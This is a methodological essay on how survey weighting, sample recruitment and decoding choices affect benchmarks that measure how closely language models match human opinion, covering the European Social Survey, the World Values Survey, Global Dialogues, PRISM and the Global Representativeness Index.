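For the weighted version, Suchecki and Florès gave each synthetic respondent the survey weight (pspwght) of the person it imitated. Weighting lowered the human $R^2$ by 7% of its value and hardly changed the models' figures, so the large gap between people and models remained.

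They left the main analysis unweighted for two reasons. They wanted to study how a person's traits relate to that person's answers, not to estimate European opinion. They also argue that applying human survey weights to a model's answers assumes that people and models have the same errors of representation. The first reason is stronger. A model does not refuse interviews, but the synthetic sample takes its mix of people from the human one. If the survey reached too many graduates, the synthetic sample will also have too many, and pspwght would help correct both.

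The researchers also avoided anweight, because it would have turned a design with 500 people per country into an estimate for the European population. With equal sample sizes, pspwght gives countries roughly equal influence, which it does not do in the full file.

Weighting could noticeably change estimates of average opinion even though the change in $R^2$ is small. Suppose 70% of graduates and 30% of other people agree with a statement, and graduates make up 60% of the sample but 40% of the population. Weighting the sample to match the population would lower estimated agreement from 54% to 46%.

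| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of graduates | 60% | 40% |
| Share who agree | 54% | 46% |
| Total variance of answers | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| Variance between graduates and others | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| $R^2$ | 0.155 | 0.155 |

Weighting changes average agreement by eight percentage points but leaves $R^2$ unchanged. The average depends on how many people are in each group, while $R^2$ measures how well education separates people who agree from people who disagree. Correlations and the participation ratio also do not depend on the level of the answers. The weighting check covers only statistics of this kind, so it supports the claim about predictability but would not support a claim about average European opinion.

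### How far weights move average answers

The direct evidence on averages comes from survey research. *Weighting for R1-R5 (DACE project, DACE WP12)* (Vehovar, Slavec and Kralj, 2013) compared unweighted, design-weighted and post-stratified averages for nine attitude questions, four of which Suchecki and Florès also used. The next table shows the difference between the unweighted and post-stratified averages for eight of the nine questions in 26 countries in Round 5 (2010–11). All the questions use a 0–10 scale.

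| Question | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.08 | 0.23 (Bulgaria) |
| Whether most people can be trusted | 0.06 | 0.17 (Slovakia) |
| Position from left to right | 0.05 | 0.20 (Bulgaria) |
| Whether people try to be fair | 0.05 | 0.16 (Ireland) |
| Whether people try to be helpful | 0.05 | 0.13 (Ireland, Slovakia, Ukraine) |
| Satisfaction with the economy | 0.05 | 0.16 (Slovakia) |
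| Trust in the European Parliament | 0.04 | 0.11 (Cyprus, Ireland) |
| Satisfaction with the government | 0.03 | 0.13 (Slovakia) |

The change averages about 0.05 points across all the questions and countries. If weighting moves answers in only one direction, a shift of this size changes a Wasserstein-based alignment score by at most 0.005. The largest shift, in Bulgarian life satisfaction, could change the score for that question by up to 0.023.

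Vehovar and colleagues report an average change of around 1% and a maximum of 8.26%, for trust in Slovakia. These percentages cover only the step from design weights to post-stratification weights. In Slovakia, the design weights raised average trust from 4.00 to 4.51, and post-stratification then lowered it to 4.17. A benchmark that used only the design weights would therefore have been further from the final figure than one that used no weights.

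In most countries, post-stratification gave more influence to people with less education, and average trust and satisfaction fell. In a few countries, including Ireland and Portugal, it had the opposite effect. In Ireland, average trust in other people rose from 5.12 without weights to 5.28 with them. If models are closer to educated people, dropping the weights could make them look too close to the population in some countries and too distant in others.

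Weighting affects some questions more than others. Vehovar, Kralj and colleagues (2014), in *Sensitivity analysis for work module*, examined 40 questions about employment and household finances in the same round. Post-stratification changed the design-weighted results by an average of 3.04%, compared with 0.84% for the nine standard questions. Results for questions about work probably change more because jobs depend heavily on age and education, which the weights adjust for.

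Relative changes can exaggerate the effect on a benchmark, because even a small change in a rare answer's share is large relative to that share. The share of people who were unemployed and looking for work changed by an average of 6.9% of its value, but by only 0.39 percentage points. For the 32 questions with answer categories, the average change was 0.70 percentage points.

| Share of respondents | Average change, in percentage points |
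|---|---|
| Unemployed and seeking work at some time in the last five years | 1.78 |
| "Very true" that the job requires learning new things | 1.19 |
| Agree that the job requires working very hard | 0.71 |
| Agree that they are paid appropriately | 0.55 |
| Find it difficult to live on present income | 0.62 |

Of the 832 results for these questions, 57 changed by more than two points. The largest average changes were in Slovakia and Ukraine, at 1.85 points each, followed by Portugal and Croatia. The researchers had found errors in the weighting for these four countries, such as mismatched codes. Both studies also used draft weights that the survey later revised. The largest changes may therefore overstate the effect of the final weights.

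Weighting changes estimates of internet use more than it changes most of these answers. CESSDA reports that design weights alone raised the estimated share of Czechs who use the internet every day from 51.9% to 55.8% in Round 8. This change and the one in Kaminska's Austrian example are both larger than the typical change in an attitude question, so the standard teaching examples are a poor guide to how much weighting would change a benchmark of values.

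These data also give an upper bound on how far weighting could move the individual scores in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. Weighting changes a group's score by the covariance between weights and scores. The confidence intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that people's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.06. In Round 5, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.18 in Finland and 0.62 in the United Kingdom. If the weights varied as much in Round 11, weighting could move the model's British score by at most 0.04 and its Finnish score by at most 0.01. If the correlation between weight and score were 0.1, the British score would move by about 0.004, far less than the 0.090 gap between Sweden and Bulgaria.

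Weighted and unweighted results can be close to each other and both be wrong. *Assessment of socio-demographic sample composition in ESS Round 8 and 9* (Koch and Briceno-Rosas, 2021) compared European Social Survey samples with the much larger European Union Labour Force Survey. The samples had too few young people and non-nationals, and too many women and married people. Post-stratification usually brought them closer to the larger survey, but in a few cases moved them further away.

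This comparison is limited because the Labour Force Survey also has nonresponse, and in about 30% of its interviews in these years, one person answered on behalf of another. Koch and Briceno-Rosas also left out education, which is hard to compare across countries but is probably one of the most important characteristics for alignment scores.

Survey researchers have tried to improve the weights with records of how interviewers reached each person. Someone who rarely opens the door may differ from other people of the same age and education, and ordinary post-stratification misses that difference. Blom's *Nonresponse Bias Adjustments* tested weights based on these contact records in the European Social Survey, using measures of political activism, trust, happiness and human values, and found that they reduced the bias in various estimates.

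### Other choices that move the scores

Several decisions about the models can change scores much more than the European weights seem to. Wightman and colleagues tested the effect of variation in the models' answers by resampling the 20 replies to each question. When they resampled only the survey respondents, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek V4's score ran from 0.608 to 0.609. When they also resampled the model's replies, it ran from 0.594 to 0.650, about 60 times as wide. But the differences between social groups and countries stayed stable, so this variation mainly affects claims about a model's overall score.

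How a researcher gets an answer from a model also matters. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with World Values Survey respondents in countries including the United States, Germany and Iran. It tested both greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with the most probable next piece of text, and sampling, in which it picks at random among the likely ones, so repeated runs can give different answers. It also compared asking for a number alone with asking the model to explain its reasoning first.

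One of the distance measures was the mean squared difference between the model's answers and the human averages, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The next table compares the models with Americans.

| Model and type of prompt | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Llama 3, reasoning first | 0.088 | 0.059 |
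| Llama 3, number only | 0.098 | 0.073 |

On the same measure, the United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. With greedy decoding and reasoning, Mistral was much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians. With sampling, it was about as far from Americans as some Western countries are from each other. The tone of a prompt had a similarly large effect on some models' positions on the cultural map.

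Weighting would probably change Mistral's sampled result of 0.022 much less than switching the decoding method, which changed it by 0.166. If weighting moved every American average by 0.005, the typical shift in the European attitude questions, the result would change by at most 0.0015. American weights are more uneven than most European ones, but even a shift of 0.02 would change the result by only about 0.006.

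Which setting looks better can depend on the distance measure. Libovický also used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which rises sharply when a model almost never gives an answer that many people give. When Llama 3 gave only a number, sampling brought its average answers closer to those of Americans but raised this divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. The two measures moved in the same direction in the other seven comparisons with Americans. Across all the countries and languages tested, their correlation was 0.465.

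Neither measure shows whether answers to different questions correlate as they do in people. For instance, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlations in repeated model runs with those among survey respondents. The distance between two human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's distance from Americans was 1.62 in the setting where its average answers were closest to theirs.

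Researchers must also decide how much each question counts. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* measures inequality between countries by dividing the standard deviation of a model's country scores by their mean. When the study switched from weighting topics equally to weighting questions equally, the ranking of models by accuracy barely changed (a correlation of 0.933), but the ranking by equality changed much more (0.567). For a score that combines accuracy and equality, the correlation was 0.750.

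With nine models, a rank correlation of 0.933 means that a model typically moved by about one place, and 0.567 means that it moved by about 2.4. Some of the movement is explained by close results, since four models had inequality values between 0.043 and 0.045 and a tiny change could reorder them. The study describes its main conclusions as stable, which fits the accuracy ranking and the country ranking (correlation 0.935). But the ranking by equality depends heavily on how much each topic counts, so it is weak evidence that one model treats countries more equally than another.

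The study calculates the human answers from unweighted counts. It divides each country's respondents into demographic groups, such as young people with high incomes, and counts every group equally in the national score. Applying survey weights within such narrow groups would probably change little. Weighting the groups by their share of the population could change the national scores more, because a group with a dozen respondents currently counts as much as one with hundreds.

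## Online samples used as global opinion

The World Values Survey and the European Social Survey select people under national sampling plans and contact them through interviewers, letters or links, a process that takes months or years. Some AI projects instead recruit paid volunteers online, often within weeks, and ask them directly about AI systems. Several of these projects present the results as global opinion.

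### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys about AI. The first seven waves had between 971 and 1,280 participants each, from roughly 55 to 65 countries, according to Hadfield and Konya. Participants spend about half an hour on a platform called Remesh, where they answer questions, write replies in their own words and vote on one another's replies. The platform translates between seven languages.

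The participants come from Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies. Banks (2025) describes the quotas in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, a case study published by Prolific. Each world region gets places in proportion to its population, so Southeast Asia, with 8.5% of the world's people, gets 8.5% of the sample. Prolific also sets quotas by sex and country in regions where it has many members. If a region has few members, anyone there can join until the places run out, so one country with many active members can fill most of the region's quota.

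The sampling frame is therefore Prolific's membership, and everyone who has not joined is in the coverage gap. As with the Guatemalan sample in the World Values Survey, nobody can calculate a true design weight. The Collective Intelligence Project has called one wave a "stratified representative sample" on its blog. Hadfield and Konya more accurately call the method "online purposive sampling", meaning that the organisers chose people to fit a plan instead of drawing them at random. One alternative is the UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), which interviewed about 1,000 people per country, mainly by telephone and in some places by dialling random numbers, which can reach people who are not online.

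Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that the organisation uses the answers as "ground truth for model evaluations", starting with tests of digital twins, which are models that imitate the answers of particular groups. In these tests, a model that imitates Prolific's Kenyan members perfectly would score higher than one that imitates Kenyans in general.

Influence on policy is harder to establish. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page invites companies and governments to submit questions or commit to considering the results. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute as partners in earlier public assemblies in 2023 and 2024. Banks reports that AI labs use the Global Dialogues data to test alignment with public values, but doesn't name any. OpenAI hosted an event about a contest for projects built on the data, which shows interest but doesn't show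 that the answers changed any model.

Descriptions of the results sometimes extend them to people who weren't surveyed. Agnew writes that more than one in ten people "across the planet" use AI for emotional support every day. If a quarter of the world's adults were offline and never used AI, 10% of online adults would be 7.5% of all adults.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Preference datasets record which of several model responses people like best. Developers can train models on these choices, so the people in the sample may influence a model's behaviour as well as its score.

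For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers planned samples of 300 people each, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. In 33 other countries, they set quotas to recruit similar numbers of people from each world region. They call only the British and American samples representative, and found some skew even in those. They write that the dataset as a whole still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

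Community Alignment is larger but covers only the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people hired through a data labelling platform. They call it the "most representative" open multilingual, multi-turn dataset of its kind. It includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in total. In a footnote, they avoid calling these subsets "representative" because the matching leaves out education and region.

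They use that word only for a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited participants to match each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States. The paper's finding that 21 models' English responses fit only 41% of people's preferences comes from this survey, not from the dataset.

| | Global Dialogues | PRISM | Community Alignment |
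|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 1,000 per wave | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Source | Prolific | Prolific | A data labelling platform |
| Languages | Seven | English | Five |
| Population it claims to represent | The world | British and American adults, in two subsamples | None, though subsets match five countries on three traits |

To test whether the choice of people matters, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, let each group choose its favourite model by average rating, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of ten chose a poor model more often than groups of 100. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Models chosen by groups of 100 white Americans suited the population slightly better on average than models chosen by groups drawn from everyone, but they suited Americans who were not white less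 well.

The ranking of models also depended on who rated them. Compared with its overall rank, Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because samples of 100 people could not reliably separate the ten best models.

### The Global Representativeness Index

Hadfield and Konya's Global Representativeness Index (GRI) puts a number on how closely a sample's mix of people matches a population's. If $p_i$ is group $i$'s share of the sample and $q_i$ its share of the population,

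$$\text{GRI} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

A score of 1 means the sample and population have identical shares of each group, and 0 means the sample contains nobody from the population's groups. In the invented country used earlier, one fifth of adults live in towns but half of the interviews take place there. The score is $1 - \frac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7$, because 30% of the interviews would have to move from town to countryside to match the population.

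For global surveys, the most demanding version combines country, gender and six age brackets into 2,699 groups. A sample of 1,000 people cannot fill them all, and Hadfield and Konya estimate that even an ideal sample of that size would score only 0.792. Global Dialogues averaged 0.342 over its first seven waves, which is "poor" on their scale. The World Values Survey averaged 0.195 over its seven waves. CIP reports that the eighth Global Dialogues wave, with 904 people, scored 0.296, the lowest so far.

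Both researchers have ties to the project they score. CIP lists Hadfield as staff and Konya as working at Remesh, whose platform hosts the dialogues. They have published their code and population figures, and they openly report the project's low marks. But CIP interprets the comparison generously on its website, concluding that "Deliberate design outperforms convenience sampling". The World Values Survey isn't a convenience sample in most countries, although its Guatemalan sample comes close.

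The next table gives CIP's scores for five survey programmes.

| Groups compared | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey | Pew, 2024 | Afrobarometer | Latinobarómetro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Country and urban or rural | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
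| Age | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Urban or rural | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Average of 13 scores | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Only the first two columns use the whole world as the target population. CIP scores the other three programmes against the countries they cover, because they claim to represent only those countries. Afrobarometer's average would fall from 0.81 to about 0.35 if it were scored against the world. The table therefore doesn't show that Pew's samples are better than the World Values Survey's.

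The World Values Survey loses most of its points on country because it leaves some countries out and interviews similar numbers of people in large and small ones. Perfectly representative samples of 1,000 people each from India and Singapore would together score only 0.504 against the two countries' combined population. On age and on urban or rural residence, the World Values Survey scores much higher than Global Dialogues.

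If "urban" and "rural" are the only categories, the Global Dialogues score of 0.63 means the rural share is off by 37 percentage points. About 45% of the world's people lived in rural areas according to the 2018 figures the index uses, so only about 8% of participants were rural, or roughly 80 people per wave.

### A lower score with a larger effective sample

The two surveys rank in the opposite order by effective sample size. For groups defined by country, gender and age, Hadfield and Konya report an average of 189 for Global Dialogues and 5,695 for the World Values Survey.

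The index depends only on the mix of people interviewed, while the effective sample size also depends on their number. Suppose one survey of the invented country interviews 1,000 people in the right proportions and another interviews 10,000, half of them in towns. The first has an index of 1 and an effective sample size of 1,000, while the second has an index of 0.7 but an effective sample size of about 7,350 after weighting. The World Values Survey averages about 57,600 interviews per wave, more than 50 times as many as Global Dialogues, so its effective sample size can be larger even if weighting reduces it by a greater proportion.

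Groups with no respondents need separate treatment. Hadfield and Konya leave these groups out, rescale the remaining population shares to add up to 1, and calculate Kish's design effect from what is left. Their effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N f}{d_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of respondents and $f$ is the share of them who belong to a group that the population figures include. If the larger survey interviewed nobody in the countryside, the formula would give an effective sample size of 10,000, because the remaining urban population would match the sample perfectly. The index would be 0.2. The World Values Survey's 5,695 likewise measures precision for the groups that it reached and says nothing about the others, which is why Hadfield and Konya recommend reporting both numbers.

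The published figures also imply puzzlingly low values of $f$. The average wave of Global Dialogues had 1,075 people and a design effect of 3.04, so 189 implies that $f$ is about 0.53. For the World Values Survey, with a design effect of 2.71, it is about 0.27. The United Nations figures cover 237 countries and areas, so they should include almost every respondent's group. Some country names or age brackets may have failed to match, or the software may have used the share of the *population* in groups with at least one respondent, which would be a more natural correction for missing groups.

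The GRI equals the sum of the smaller of $p_i$ and $q_i$ across all groups, so it cannot exceed the share of respondents whose group has a match. If only 27% of World Values Survey respondents were in a matched group, the survey could not have scored above 0.27, however good its samples were.

The calculation also leaves out some respondents from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. CIP counts 62,927, but the release that Hadfield and Konya cite has more than 93,000. If whole countries dropped out, the survey's score for that wave is too low. The survey's averages also include its first wave, which had only 9,144 respondents in the early 1980s and has little bearing on benchmarks that use wave 7. But excluding the smaller early waves would barely change the averages, since waves with 60,000 or more respondents scored between 0.17 and 0.22.

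The index also depends on how its target weights each group. By default, it weights groups by population, so every person in the world counts equally. Hadfield and Konya offer a second version that uses the square root of each group's population, which would reduce the ratio of India's weight to Uruguay's from about 400 to about 20. When groups are defined by country, the fifth Global Dialogues wave scores 0.592 with population weights and 0.506 with square-root weights.

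### Selection that the index cannot detect

The GRI measures the sample before weighting. Analysts can use population-size weights to correct much of the World Values Survey's imbalance between countries. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that a low-scoring sample can give unbiased estimates after weighting, and that estimates from a high-scoring sample can still be biased if the people sampled within each group are unusual.

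Online recruitment makes the second problem likely. Suppose half of a country's rural adults are online, and 70% of them welcome AI in schools, but only 30% of the offline half do. An online survey will put rural support at about 70%, when the true figure is 50%. Recruiting the right number of rural people would bring the urban and rural score to 1, but the estimate for rural people would still be 20 points too high.

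The statistician Xiao-Li Meng described this kind of error in a 2018 paper on large datasets. For a sample of $n$ people from a population of $N$, the difference between the sample average and the true average is exactly

$$\bar y_{\text{sample}} - \bar y_{\text{population}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between people's answers and whether they are in the sample. The formula is another form of the covariance between weights and answers, with sample membership replacing the weight. Random selection, unlike volunteering, keeps $\rho$ close to zero.

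The middle term is huge for a world population, so a tiny correlation can cause a large error. Suppose half of the world's 6 billion adults view AI favourably, and these supporters are one and a half times as likely as everyone else to join an online survey about it. The survey will show 60% support. With 1,000 participants, the correlation behind this 10-point error is only about 0.00008. A random sample of 25 people would typically be off by the same amount on this question. The GRI and Kish's design effect would not detect the error if supporters had the same mix of ages, genders and countries as everyone else.

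A larger sample recruited in the same way can mislead readers more. With 100,000 participants, the estimate would still be 60%, but the usual margin of error would shrink from three points to 0.3, giving readers more confidence in the same wrong answer. Meng called this the big data paradox.

Refusals and coverage gaps can create a correlation between taking part and opinion in the World Values Survey too. There is reason to expect a larger one when an online panel answers questions about AI, because being online affects both who takes part and what they think of the technology.

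A survey of Facebook users during the COVID-19 pandemic shows how far an online sampling frame can differ from a population. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that about 40% of Indian adults actively used Facebook in 2021, and that 76% of those users were men. Weighting the survey by age and gender only partly corrected the sample, leaving the share of women 14 percentage points away from the share among Indian adults. The weights did not include education or rural residence, and a second Indian survey that weighted on both came closer to the census on these characteristics.

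### AI users as the target population

People who use AI systems might be a better target for some benchmarks than the world's adults. A company checking whether its assistant suits its customers has little need for the opinions of people who never use it. An online sample comes closer to the population of AI users. In PRISM, 84% of participants had already used a language model, directly or inside another product.

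The case for a target population of AI users is much weaker when the claim is about public values. AI can affect people who don't use it, for example when an employer or a government office does. A target made up of users also leaves out people who tried a model and disliked it, so a model's alignment score could rise because people who disagree with it stop using it. Such a target would also reproduce unequal access. If AI users in India had the same gender mix as Facebook users there in 2021, men would count about three times as much as women in a score for India.

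The choice has a measurable effect even among AI users. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults recruited through Prolific, all of whom had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou weighted the sample to match AI users instead of all adults.

No census of AI users exists, so Zou estimated their composition. For each combination of age and education, Zou multiplied the number of American adults by the share who use AI, taken from Pew surveys. Zou weighted the sample to match these estimates, then compared the results with those from other weighting methods and from a version that matched the sample to all American adults.

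| Weighting | Design effect | ChatGPT is main assistant | Gemini is main assistant | Average change across four estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI users, by age and education | 1.13 | 58.2% | 25.4% | – |
| None | – | 59.6% | 24.6% | 0.56 points |
| AI users, with industry added | 1.54 | 58.0% | 25.2% | 0.74 points |
| AI users, with estimated income and employment added | 2.24 | 55.5% | 27.3% | 1.58 points |
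| All adults | 3.20 | 52.0% | 30.5% | 3.56 points |

The other two estimates were the share of people whose main assistant is Claude and the share concerned about how companies use their data. Changing the target population to all adults moved the four estimates by an average of 3.56 percentage points, more than twice as much as any change in method for the same target. Dropping the weights moved them by about half a point.

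The sample contains only AI users, so the last row does not describe American adults. Weighting to all adults only gives more influence to the kinds of users who are rare in the sample, such as older people, and leaves an effective sample size of about 620. The real difference between users and the public could be larger or smaller on any question both can answer. Three of the four estimates are also about which product people use, so they are weak evidence of how much an alignment score on moral or political questions would change.

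Zou's method depends on knowing how AI use varies with age and education, which Pew measures in the United States. To define the world's AI users the same way, researchers would need these rates for every country and would have to update them as more people start using AI.
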